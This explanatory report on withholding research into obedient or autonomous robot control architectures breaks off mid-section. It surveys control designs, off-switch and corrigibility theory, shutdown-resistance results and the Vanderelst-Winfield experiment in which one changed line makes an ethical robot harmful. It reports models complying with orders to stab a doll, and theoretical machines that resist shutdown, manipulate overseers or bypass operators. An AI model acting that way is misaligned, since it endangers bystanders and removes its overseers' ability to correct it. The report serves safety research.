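# Whether to withhold research on obedient or autonomous robot control systems

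## What obedience and autonomy mean in a robot's control system

A control architecture is the way a robot's software is organised to turn sensing, goals and orders into action. Two robots with identical arms, cameras and motors can respond very differently to the same order if their architectures differ. In an obedient architecture, the software carries out the orders of an operator, the person or body with authority over the robot, without judging them. In an autonomous architecture, the software chooses some of its own goals or actions, or can refuse an order. A malicious operator can order an obedient robot to injure someone, and an autonomous robot can choose badly or act on goals that an intruder has altered. Robotics researchers therefore have to decide, as nuclear physicists and biologists have, whether to hold back some of what they could build or publish.

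### Four kinds of control architecture

*An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) sorts a controller's work into three levels, which gives a simple way to compare architectures. At the top level, the controller generates a long-term goal, such as delivering a package to room 221. It then translates the goal into tasks (follow the corridor, open the door) and the tasks into motor actions (raise the arm to the doorknob, turn the wrist).

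A sense-plan-act controller has all three levels. It reads the sensors, updates an internal model of the surroundings, and searches for a sequence of actions that will reach the goal if the model is right. The robot then executes the sequence, and the cycle repeats. A person or another program can inspect the plan before the robot executes it. But the plan depends on the model's accuracy, so the planner cannot allow for a person missing from the model.

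Behaviour-based control runs several simple behaviours at once, without a model or a plan. Each behaviour links a sensor reading directly to a motor command, such as going forward, turning away from anything close, or heading for the charger. When two behaviours conflict, a priority order set by the designer determines which command reaches the motors. Vanderelst and Winfield note that such designs typically have only the action level. A robot built this way reacts quickly, but a spoken order has no effect on it unless someone has built a behaviour for that order.

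A designer can also add a supervising module to an existing controller without changing the controller itself. The ethical layer that Vanderelst and Winfield propose, for example, predicts the results of possible actions and uses a rule to block or enforce some of them. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a more recent module, a monitor for robots controlled by a large language model. Before each action, the monitor evaluates "guards", conditions on that type of action given the current scene. After each action, it evaluates "invariants", conditions that must hold throughout. It checks a list of abort conditions at both points. Any violation halts the robot, and the monitor then rejects every further action from the planner.

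The newest kind is a learned policy that follows spoken or written instructions. Most current examples are vision-language-action models: networks that developers first train on images and text, then train further to output robot motion. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe one from the company Physical Intelligence. It has about 5 billion parameters. Some 4 billion of them belong to a vision-language model that processes the camera images and the instruction, and 860 million to an "action expert" that generates a short run of motor commands, which roboticists call an action chunk. The training objective is, approximately,

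$$\max_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{\theta}(A_i \mid O_i, C_i)$$

The sum runs over the $N$ examples in the training data. In example $i$, $A_i$ is the recorded chunk of actions, $O_i$ is what the robot observed just before, and $C_i$ is the context, which includes the instruction and anything that accompanies it. The model assigns those actions the probability $p_{\theta}$. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible given the observations and context. No term in the formula measures whether the robot ought to carry out the instruction, so if the policy ever refuses one, that tendency has to come from the data or another part of the system.

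In earlier models in the family, the context was a short description of the task. For π0.7, the team added the next subtask in words ("open the fridge door"), images generated to show how the scene should look a moment later, and labels for speed, quality and mistakes. The labels let the team train on clumsy and failed attempts without teaching the robot to be clumsy, because the prompt can specify high quality and no mistakes at run time.

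Language models can also drive robots more directly by choosing among learned skills, writing control code, or directing a lower-level policy (*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, 2026). Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 combines the two approaches, using a reasoning model to take the instruction and plan the steps, and a vision-language-action model to produce the movements (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, 2026).

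### Goal, means and veto

Who sets the goal, who chooses the means, and who can veto an action are three separate questions about these designs. A single scale from obedient to autonomous, with learned policies near the autonomous end, combines them.

| Architecture | Who sets the goal | Who chooses the means | Who can veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense-plan-act | The operator | The planner, by search | Nobody, unless the designer writes limits into the planner |
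| Behaviour-based | Mostly the designer; the operator can switch behaviours on and off | The designer, through fixed links from sensor to motor | Any behaviour with higher priority |
| Controller with a supervising module | The operator | The controller underneath, though some modules can impose an action | The module, under its designer's rules |
| Learned policy | The operator, in words | The trained network, or a person coaching it | No dedicated part, unless someone adds one |

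A robot running π0.7 has great freedom in how it pursues a goal but, by design, none in choosing the goal, so under the definitions above it is both obedient and autonomous. Control over the means can also pass from a person to a high-level policy while the motor model stays the same. Ai and colleagues had a person talk the robot step by step through a new job, loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. They can then use the record of that coaching to train a high-level policy that gives the same kind of instructions, after which the robot does the job without human help. A simple behaviour-based machine is nearly the reverse of π0.7. It has almost no discretion, yet its collision-avoidance behaviour always overrides an order to go forward when the two conflict.

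"The operator sets the goal" leaves open who counts as the operator and how a robot can tell whether a goal has been set. In Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"* (2017), Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, who worked together on robots that can refuse orders, imagine a care robot that leaves an elderly person asleep on a park bench because a passing prankster has ordered it to buy him a pizza. The robot is obedient, but to the wrong person. Learned policies may also lack any internal representation of whether someone has given an order at all. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) examines four approaches and finds that this representation is missing from all of them. It argues that a robot without an instruction should hold still by default, and that none of the four approaches is enough to meet this requirement.

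Separating the goal, the means and the veto also makes it easier to locate a danger. A bad operator can give the robot a harmful goal. A robot that perceives or plans poorly can do harm while carrying out a decent order. A veto can fail to trigger, or someone can rewrite the rule behind it. A change that removes one of these dangers may leave the others as they were or make them worse.

### One order, four robots

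In *Why robots need to be able to say 'No'* (The Conversation, April 2016), Scheutz describes a useful case for testing each architecture. Someone tells a kitchen robot standing behind a human chef to lift a knife and walk forward. Either action alone is harmless. Scheutz argues that if the robot cannot avoid stabbing the chef, it has to stop walking or leave the knife where it is.

With sense-plan-act control, the robot's actions depend on its model of its surroundings and its own body. If the model contains the cook as an obstacle and the order allows a detour, the planner routes the robot around her. If the order requires the robot to go straight ahead, the planner finds no clear path and the robot stays put, as it would if a refrigerator were in the way. To an onlooker, this failed search would look like a refusal. If the model includes the robot's outline but not the knife in its hand,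 the planner can approve a path on which the robot's body misses the cook but the blade hits her back.

The behaviour-based robot needs ready-made behaviours for lifting and walking. With those, it lifts the knife and walks towards the cook, and only collision avoidance can stop it. Suppose collision avoidance stops the robot when a range sensor in its chest detects anything nearer than 50 centimetres, and the outstretched hand holds the tip of the blade 70 centimetres ahead of the sensor. After the blade touches the cook, the robot moves another 20 centimetres before it stops, so it stabs the cook even though the collision-avoidance veto works exactly as its designer intended.

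With a supervising module, the result depends on whether someone wrote the relevant rule. A rule might forbid walking with a blade while a person stands within a metre ahead. The robot can still lift the knife, because lifting breaks no rule. Walking would then break the rule, so the monitor halts everything. If the monitor works like the one in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, it also rejects all later actions, including putting the knife down. The robot then stands behind the cook with a raised knife until someone intervenes. This is much better than letting the robot walk with the knife, as it would without the rule, but a monitor that can only veto actions cannot choose a good way out of the situation.

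The learned policy is the hardest case to predict. A high-level model would probably split the order into "pick up the knife" and "walk forward", and the motor model would generate movements resembling those that followed similar words in training. In *CLIFT* (2026), which adapts a Gemini Robotics model to a walking humanoid, the policy issues arm positions and walking speeds in 1.6-second chunks and replans only after finishing each one. At a slow walk of half a metre per second, the robot covers 80 centimetres between plans. Other systems offer some protection to people nearby. Google reported a 43% gain in safely completed tasks around people for Gemini Robotics 2.5, the November 2026 successor to Gemini Robotics 2, according to NDTV's *Google Teaches Household Robots To Keep Children And Pets Safe*. A robot that steers around people might still obey the order, changing only its path to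 carry the knife past the cook.

In September 2026 the benchmarking company Robocurve ran a test similar to the knife order. It set a loaf of bread, a realistic baby doll and a long knife in front of a pair of robot arms and ordered the system controlling them to stab whatever was not bread. Claude Fable 5.1, a language model, refused in all 20 trials. GPT-6 Astra, controlling the arms in the same way, went ahead in 19 of 20. The third system, MolmoAct2, is a vision-language-action model, which converts images and instructions directly into motion. ČT24's *„Probodni, co není chleba.“ AI vícekrát poslechla, robot „útočil“ na panenku* points out that MolmoAct2 cannot answer in words, so it cannot state a refusal. When it fails to act, observers cannot tell whether it refused or tried and failed.

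The doll result may not hold for the cook. Robocurve also ordered four dangerous acts that sound innocent, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner, and the two language models went ahead in 158 of 160 trials. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, the doll task was the only one that named a violent act and the only one with a human-like target, so the test cannot separate the effect of the words from the effect of the target. "Lift the knife and walk forward" has a human target but doesn't name a violent act, so even Fable, which had a perfect record on the doll, might well obey.

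### Dual use and the forms of restraint

A kitchen robot's ability to carry a knife makes it both useful and dangerous, a property usually called dual use. The term has two senses that people often confuse. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, trace it to the US Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s, which applied it to technologies that underlie weapons of mass destruction and also have peaceful purposes. In arms control and export control, it now means technology with both civilian and military uses. In wider debates, it means work with a good primary purpose and a secondary, harmful use that its developers did not intend. For example, an army's use of a delivery robot to carry water fits the military sense but need not be harmful, while a burglar ordering a household robot to unlock the door fits only the broad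 sense. Righetti and Boulanin adopt the broad sense, which suits control architectures better because much of the possible harm would happen in kitchens and factories.

Research restraint covers any decision to slow, stop or limit access to a piece of work. It can come at very different points:

- Not starting: researchers leave a line of work alone because of where it might lead.
- Moratorium: they agree to pause, with or without a stated condition for resuming.
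- Not publishing: they finish the work and keep the result to themselves.
- Redaction: they publish the finding and leave out the details that would help someone misuse it.
- Limited functionality: they release a version that can do less.
- Staged release: they release the parts over time and watch for misuse in between.
- Gated access: they supply the work only to people or organisations that they trust and that accept terms of use.

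Righetti and Boulanin treat openness in research as a continuum. They reserve pausing research and withholding publication for cases of massive misuse and severe harm, and think that closing research indiscriminately would be very damaging.

Instruction-following robots sit at different points on that continuum. Physical Intelligence published its π0.5 paper in April 2025 and released the code and weights that September. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* describes the model as still widely used as a base for new systems more than a year later. For Gemini Robotics 2, Google DeepMind opened the planning model to developers but limited the two motor models to early-access partners. Parada gives no reason for the split, and a company protecting a product would restrict much the same models as one worried about misuse. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that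 Gemini Robotics 2.5 has also gone to partners such as Apptronik and Boston Dynamics but not to the public.

In this case, Google withholds the trained weights, but its announcement publicly describes the architecture, a planner above a motor model. Restricting access can keep a finished model from some people, but to withhold an architecture, researchers have to decide earlier, when they start the work or publish the idea, and the least evidence exists then. Righetti and Boulanin observe that a theoretical paper is less "misuse-ready" than mature software, because turning it into something harmful takes more effort, and that the possible misuses of abstract work may not be clear yet.

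### What would count as a dangerous architecture

Can a robot control architecture itself be dangerous enough to withhold, and what evidence would show that it is? A rule can restrict an application by naming its purpose, as with an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An architecture serves whatever goals people give it, so the same one can make a robot stab the cook or put away the watering can. Showing that an architecture has a harmful use is too weak a test, because all four architectures can lead to the stabbing under some conditions.

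Better evidence for withholding a design would be a comparison in which the robot, task and operator stayed the same and changing the architecture led to more harm. The harm would have to recur on other robots and tasks. It would also have to persist after the obvious repairs, because if a small addition fixes the fault, that is a reason to publish the addition. Finally, withholding would have to make a difference, and it can't if any competent group could rebuild the design from what is already public.

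In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), researchers gave language models harmful requests as text, then let the same models control a robot arm. Six models refused 72% of the text requests but only 18% of 612 trials on a physical arm. The study compares answering with acting, rather than one robot architecture with another, but it suggests that the control loop around a model can matter as much as the model. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) offers an explanation: the ordinary control loop chooses the next motion but has no step for deciding whether to proceed. When the researchers asked the model that second question separately, it could recognise the hazard. If that holds up, the dangerous architecture is easy to repair, and the case for keeping it secret is weak. However, the team tested one model on one robot and evaluated only the first decision, from recorded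 images. A preliminary negative result, meaning an early finding from a small or narrow study that an approach fails or is dangerous, usually rests on one comparison on one machine, before anyone has repeated the experiment or tested a repair.

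## Mathematical models of when a robot should obey

A theorem about obedience applies to every robot that meets its assumptions, so it avoids the main weakness of testing one machine, which is that the result may not hold for others. Its main weakness is that real robots may not meet those assumptions. Most of the theory builds on three papers from 2015 to 2017. All three describe a robot that chooses the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number that ranks outcomes and the expectation is an average weighted by probability. The papers differ mainly in how the robot gets its utilities.

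### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the question to one decision. A robot could take some action, but it does not know the action's value to the human, $U$. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, who then gets $U$. It can switch itself off, which gives her 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, and she then either lets it go ahead ($U$) or presses the off switch (0). The robot's only aim is to maximise her utility, so its only reason to avoid being off is that she might lose what she would have gained from the action.

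Without her help, the robot's best choice is worth $\max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$, because it acts if the average value is positive and switches off if not. Now suppose she is rational and knows $U$. She allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative, so if the robot waits she always gets the larger of $U$ and 0. That larger number is never below $U$ and never below 0, which means its average cannot be below either alternative:

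$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

The left side is the value of waiting. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a choice. Here the information is her decision, which reveals whether $U$ is positive. The argument fails if her decision is unrelated to $U$. For example, a robot would have no reason to wait if its off switch responded only to lightning.

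Suppose a kitchen robot is about to empty a pot of soup into the bin. With probability 0.9 the soup has gone off, and throwing it out is worth +10 to the operator. With probability 0.1 it is tonight's dinner, and throwing it out is worth −20 to her. Acting at once has an expected value of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 20 = 7$. If the robot waits for her decision, she lets it throw out the bad soup and stops it from throwing out the dinner, so waiting has an expected value of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$.

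Now let her decide wrongly with probability $e$, whichever soup it is. She approves the good action with probability $1-e$ and the bad one with probability $e$, so waiting is worth

$$0.9 \times 10 \times (1-e) \;-\; 0.1 \times 20 \times e \;=\; 9 - 11e$$

Acting is better than waiting when $9 - 11e < 7$, which means $e > 2/11$, or about 0.18. For example, this robot should act without waiting if its operator is right only four times out of five.

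That threshold depends heavily on the robot's confidence. If the robot puts the chance of bad soup at 0.99 instead of 0.9, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth $9.9 - 10.1e$, so an error rate of 2% is enough to make the robot act without waiting. If the robot is overconfident and the true chance is still 0.9, then with a 5% error rate the operator gets 7 on average, instead of the 8.45 she would get if the robot waited.

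In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the human errs mostly when little is at stake, rather than at a constant rate. The human lets an action through with probability $1/(1+\exp(-U/\beta))$, where a larger $\beta$ means a more erratic human. Under this rule, the robot in the soup example should stop waiting once the operator wrongly blocks the good action about 21% of the time and wrongly allows the bad one about 6% of the time. Their example of someone who should not have an off switch is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any pattern of human error and any belief about $U$, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) uses a fixed probability that the human acts rationally, much like the constant $e$ here.

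Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested how a robot's uncertainty about what people want affects its deference and usefulness, using a version of the model where the robot receives a noisy signal of the human's preference. The human got the most value when the robot's uncertainty matched what the signal justified. Beyond a certain point, extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less useful. This loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from, and a household robot has a great many.

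The original game also gives the human all the information that the robot has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption, and the guarantee no longer holds. In its example, an assistant has code that will delete some files and suits either the old or the new version of the user's operating system. The assistant can see which version the code suits, only the user knows which version she runs, and all four combinations are equally likely. Matching code is worth +3 on the old system and +5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system (−5), while old code fails harmlessly on the new one (−1). If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on the old system, where running the code averages −1, and agree on the new one, where it averages +2, for an overall average of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking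 and asks only about new code, the overall average is 1.75.

The best assistant in this example sometimes bypasses the user, even though neither is irrational or malicious. Garber and colleagues show that the guarantee holds again if the human knows everything the assistant knows, or if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. But giving the human only somewhat more information can make the best assistant defer less. A robot working behind a wall, with sensors its operator cannot read, is in roughly the assistant's position.

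These models may describe few real robots. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that deference weakens when the human is irrational or the agent is overconfident. It also conjectures that systems normally treat their goal as settled, though it acknowledges competing conjectures. The conjecture looks plausible for the robots in the previous section. The training objective of π0.7, for example, contains no estimate of the operator's utility, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that robot to defer to anyone.

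### Learning what the operator wants from her orders

In the off-switch game, the robot starts with some uncertainty, but a robot in use would have to learn its operator's preferences, most obviously from her orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this as a series of rounds. In each round, the human orders one action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as strength and temperature for coffee. Only the human knows the weights. She usually orders the best action, and the worse an action is, the less often she orders it.

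Two measures describe the robot's behaviour in round $n$. Obedience is the probability that the robot's action $a_n$ matches the order $o_n$, and the autonomy advantage is the average extra value the human gets compared with having her order followed:

$$\mathcal{O}_n = P(a_n = o_n), \qquad \Delta_n = \mathbb{E}[R(a_n) - R(o_n)]$$

A robot that always follows orders has an obedience of 1 and an advantage of 0. Any positive advantage therefore requires some disobedience.

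Milli and colleagues prove that a robot which updates its estimate of the weights correctly, and acts on the average estimate, never does worse in expectation than a blindly obedient one. The two do equally well only if the human never errs. The estimating robot can do better because each order gives it a little information about the weights, along with some error. Over many orders the errors average out, and eventually the robot knows the weights well enough to follow an order only when it calls for the best available action.

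Their simulations used ten actions, ten features and randomly drawn weights. The robot picked the weights that made the orders so far most likely (the maximum-likelihood estimate). Over time, its advantage rose towards the maximum and its obedience fell. When the human was more erratic, the eventual advantage was larger because there were more mistakes to correct, but it took longer to reach because the orders were poorer evidence.

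This robot also has two useful safety properties. It follows the first order whenever some possible set of weights would make that order best, given a loose limit on the size of the weights. It also takes the same actions even if the designer has misjudged how erratic the human is. The theoretically optimal robot has neither property, which is a decent argument for building this cruder one.

A robot can disobey when it shouldn't if its model lacks something the human cares about. Suppose the coffee robot tracks strength and temperature but not noise, and its owner orders the slow hand grinder because the baby is asleep. The robot takes the order for a mistake and starts the electric grinder. In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and their advantage could turn negative, meaning the owner would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed.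 Extra features did much less harm. A robot that also tracked the colour of the cup would learn that colour doesn't matter to the owner. In the simulations, robots with extra features obeyed more than robots with the true model and still eventually reached the full advantage.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for features missing from a robot's model. The robot always obeys the first ten orders, and for each one it works out what it would have done if that order were its only evidence. If the model is good, this choice should match the order nearly every time. If the two often differ, the model probably lacks a feature, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulation, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and just as well when none were.

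The paper recommends aiming for robots that decide intelligently when to follow orders, and making sure that robots err on the side of obedience in the meantime. That is sensible given the evidence, but the evidence comes from simulated humans who follow the same formula the robot assumes. Real people also misunderstand the situation, change their minds and repeat the same mistake, and repeated mistakes don't average out. The value at stake is also value for the robot's "owner", as the paper puts it.

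### Conditions for accepting correction

The third paper is the oldest and the most pessimistic. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, ask how to build a machine that accepts correction even though its goals may be wrong. They call such a machine corrigible, and study a small version of the problem in which programmers can press a shutdown button. A satisfactory utility function should meet five conditions:

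1. The machine shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the pressing.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. It builds other machines only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious design gives the machine its normal utility until its shutdown button is pressed, and a fixed reward for shutting down after that. Suppose normal work is worth 10. If shutting down is worth 0, the machine gains by keeping people away from the button. If it is worth 20, the machine gains by getting someone to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. Setting the two values equal removes both incentives, but only until the value of normal work changes.

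Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had suggested making a machine indifferent to such an event. Soares and colleagues turn a variation on this idea into a correction term. If the button is pressed, the machine gets its shutdown utility plus

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a]$$

where $a$ is its earlier action, $U_N$ its normal utility and $U_S$ its shutdown utility. The term compensates the machine exactly for what it loses by shutting down. It now has no reason to pay even a tiny cost to change the chance of a press, and it does shut down when told.

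It fails in two other ways. First, it breaks the fourth condition. Suppose the machine is writing control software for heavy construction equipment. It could make the equipment stop when someone presses the button, but it will not if doing so is even slightly inconvenient, because the correction term cancels whatever the machine would lose in a bad shutdown.

In the other failure, the machine gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The machine rates each plan by the score it expects if the button stays up, which would then happen only after heads, so this plan scores 10. The machine therefore breaks the third condition by building the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

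Soares and colleagues also objected to uncertainty about utility as a remedy, a year before the off-switch game made it central to the argument. Suppose the programmers tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction but leave it unsure what satisfies them. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tries to stop it drugging people. The two papers are compatible. In the off-switch game, the robot benefits from waiting because it treats a press of the switch as evidence about $U$. The drugging machine has the wrong idea of what counts as evidence, and the theorem does not show how to correct it.

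*Corrigibility* makes a striking claim about research restraint, that failing to produce corrigible agents seems "sufficient reason to give up on a project, approach, or methodology". Its mathematics supports only the narrower claim that particular utility functions fail in a model with three time steps. The paper presents these as toy models and leaves open whether some other design would work, so the negative result is preliminary. How far to generalise such results is a separate question.

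Later work has narrowed the gap, at least in theory. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) claims a construction that meets the first three conditions and the fifth, with an extension for the fourth. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) extends the earlier negative results by showing that no single reward function can satisfy all five conditions across a class of environments where the machine can tamper with its own reward and some catastrophes score well. He then avoids this problem by ranking five separate utilities. Deference comes first, followed by keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a loss of deference.

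The drawback is that Nayebi's machine always waits for approval. The walking humanoid in *CLIFT* replans every 1.6 seconds, so if it asked once per plan, its operator would face 2,250 requests an hour. Nayebi also lists robot control as an open problem, because extending the measure of irreversible effects to continuous movement is unfinished.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions both pessimism about shutdown and the proposed remedies. He examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in which an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if its shutdown button is not pressed will reliably prevent the button from being pressed. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something foul than drop it, but drops it when told. Thorstad takes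 this as a reason to distinguish what an agent prefers unconditionally from what it prefers under a given condition. He also argues that the proposed technical solutions greatly reduce performance, so designers need to know how common resistance to shutdown is before adopting them.

### A harmful order in the same models

Nayebi proves that a machine can meet the single-round conditions for corrigibility and still do harm on average, and that a beneficial machine can violate them. His own design is guaranteed to be beneficial only if a vigilant human overseer stops the machine whenever shutting down would be better for the task. He measures benefit to the human in the game, so if she wants something harmful, her vigilance helps bring it about.

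A variant of the soup example, made up for this report with invented numbers, can show how much this matters. The operator now wants the robot to tip the hot soup out of the window onto a neighbour she dislikes. If nobody is watching, which has probability 0.9, this is worth +10 to her. If somebody is watching, she gets into trouble and loses 20. Only she can see the street. The game is the same as before, except that the neighbour loses 30 whenever the soup goes out of the window.

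| Robot's choice | Operator | Neighbour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 7 | −30 | −23 |
| Wait for the operator | 9 | −27 | −18 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The off-switch game counts only the operator's column, where waiting ranks first and switching off ranks last. Switching off ranks first in the total, and waiting is still slightly better than acting because the operator, for her own sake, calls the robot off when somebody is watching.

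With an error rate of $e$, waiting is still worth $9 - 11e$ to her, but the total is now $-18 + 13e$, which rises as she gets worse at judging the street. The robot of Milli and colleagues would make up for her mistakes by learning, after enough orders, what she enjoys and carrying it out more reliably than if it followed her instructions. All of this would count as autonomy advantage.

A model built specifically for refusal has the same gap. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) describes a game in which a leader proposes actions and a follower can block them, as a guide dog does when its handler tries to step into traffic. The follower gains a point for blocking an action that would harm the leader and loses one for blocking any other. Hornig and Mirsky show that if a safe path to the goal exists, the best play reaches the goal. They also identify "safety traps",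 situations with no way to the goal, in which the follower can go on blocking harmful orders indefinitely. But the game counts only harm to the leader, so the follower would refuse an order to scald the neighbour only if obeying would also harm the leader, for instance because somebody was watching.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, address this gap by distinguishing direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals regardless of the harm to others, from social alignment, which takes into account everyone affected. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise treats alignment as a relation among four parties, including society, and notes that a user may use an assistant against other people. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the soup robot has excellent direct alignment, as would a police robot that a government sends against its critics.

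The natural fix is to include the neighbour's payoff in the robot's utility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the human in their model could represent the whole human race, but they leave adding even a second human to future work. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a robot that serves several people and maximises the sum of their payoffs. They point out that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply, and that people may strategically mislead the robot about what they want. In the soup case, an operator who convinced the robot that her fun was worth 40 instead of 10 would outweigh the neighbour's 30.

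A robot that counts the neighbour's loss would switch itself off whatever the operator wanted, so its architecture is autonomous and has the dangers of autonomy. If someone reversed the sign of the neighbour's term, the robot would count her injury as a gain. Acting at once would then be worth 37 and waiting 36, so the robot would scald her without giving the operator a chance to stop it.

None of this settles whether to withhold an obedient design. Suppose, in the same illustration, that a fraction $q$ of operators give orders like the one about the neighbour, each doing harm $h$ when the robot carries it out, and the rest only want old soup thrown away. With robots that wait, the average total per order is $9 - 0.9hq$, which is positive as long as $q$ is below $10/h$. If the harm is 30, obedient robots do more good than harm unless at least a third of operators are malicious. If the harm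 is 3,000, one malicious operator in 300 is enough to cancel out the good. The theorems don't give values for $q$ or $h$. They also don't include how much withholding the design would change. If the operator can tip the pot out of the window herself, withholding it doesn't protect the neighbour.

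## The experiment that turned a helpful robot into a harmful one

In the soup example, reversing the sign of one term made a considerate robot scald the neighbour. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), the roboticists Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield made almost the same change to a real robot. Changing one line of its program turned it from a helper into a rival, and changing that line again turned it into a saboteur. They concluded that there are "serious doubts" about building ethical decisions into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. Vanderelst and Winfield had built ethical robots themselves, but the experiment behind their warning is very small.

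### A rescuer that kept changing course

The work began with simpler robots at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Winfield (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describes an experiment he ran with Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu. They treated a square of floor as a hole. One robot, the A-robot (A for Asimov), had the hole's location and had to get past it to reach a goal. Another, the H-robot, stood in for a human who could not see the hole and headed straight for it.

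The A-robot had a "consequence engine", a simulation of itself and its surroundings that predicted the result of each possible action. If every action would leave the human equally safe, the robot chose one that was safe for itself. Otherwise it chose the action that left the human safest. The A-robot could help only by driving into the H-robot's path, which triggered the H-robot's collision avoidance and sent it away from the hole. This worked in every run.

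*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) explains how the program chose an action. The program gave each action a weighted score based on how close it would bring the robot to its goal, whether it would endanger the robot or a human, and how close it would bring the robot to the humans. The program then chose the action with the highest score.

The team then sent a second H-robot towards the hole at the same time as the first. They wrote no rule for choosing between the two, partly because they thought ethicists should write it. In 33 runs, the A-robot saved one H-robot 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. Videos of the failures showed it setting off towards one H-robot, turning towards the other, and reaching neither in time, which Winfield calls dithering. The scoring did not favour finishing a rescue the robot had begun, so a small shift in position could presumably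 reverse its choice.

That looks easy to repair. A reader of Winfield's post pointed out that in one of Asimov's novels, a robot facing two equally bad options picks one at random and sticks to it. Making the A-robot keep its first choice unless the alternative became much better might also work. Science News Explores' *Teaching robots right from wrong* overstates the failure by reporting that the robot "usually" ends up saving neither. In 19 of 33 runs, it saved at least one.

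### A separate layer for ethics

The next version ran on Naos, humanoid robots about 60 cm tall, and had a separate module for ethics called the ethical layer. In Vanderelst and Winfield's design, this layer scores the predicted result of each action. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the 2014 robot evaluated every action on a grid of positions, while the Nao sampled only a few. Vanderelst and Winfield also proposed a module to explain the robot's choices to people, but did not build it for their experiments.

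They gave the layer a version of Asimov's laws, in which the robot protects humans first, obeys orders second and protects itself third. When a human ordered the robot to walk to a spot that the layer rated as dangerous, it went. The order removed the robot's safety from the score, and the human was standing still, so every action scored the same and the layer did not interfere. In another test, the human ordered the robot to one place and then walked towards danger somewhere else. The robot blocked the human's path before carrying out the order. It therefore obeyed immediately unless it predicted that the human would come to harm.

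When two humans were walking into danger, the robot went to the slower one, who was further from danger and could have waited. Its designers had not foreseen this. The layer selected the single action with the best predicted result and did not account for what the robot could do next. For example, if the robot could stop the slow walker 80 cm from danger but the fast one only 30 cm from it, stopping the slow walker would score higher.

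Vanderelst and Winfield proposed formal verification, which means checking mathematically whether software can produce unwanted behaviour. Researchers had already tried this on the 2014 design, replacing its weighted scores with logical comparisons of how severe an outcome was and who suffered it. A separate layer makes such checks easier because engineers can examine it without the rest of the robot. Vanderelst and Winfield also listed adaptability as an advantage, since different users might prefer different ethical settings, but by 2018 they regarded adjustable settings as a danger.

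### The shell game

*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* begins with an imaginary swindler who hides a ball under one of two cups. The player has a robot assistant, Walter, whose X-ray vision shows him where the ball is. If she reaches for the wrong cup, Walter stops her and points to the correct one.

Vanderelst and Winfield ran the real version with two Naos in a 3 by 2.5 m arena. Two white circles on the floor served as buttons, and a robot pressed one by walking onto it. The red Nao played the human, who did not know which button was correct. The blue Nao played Walter and received this information at the start of each trial. Four overhead cameras tracked both robots 30 times a second, so the experiment did not test Walter's own vision.

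About once a second, Walter's ethical layer went through three steps, each in its own module:

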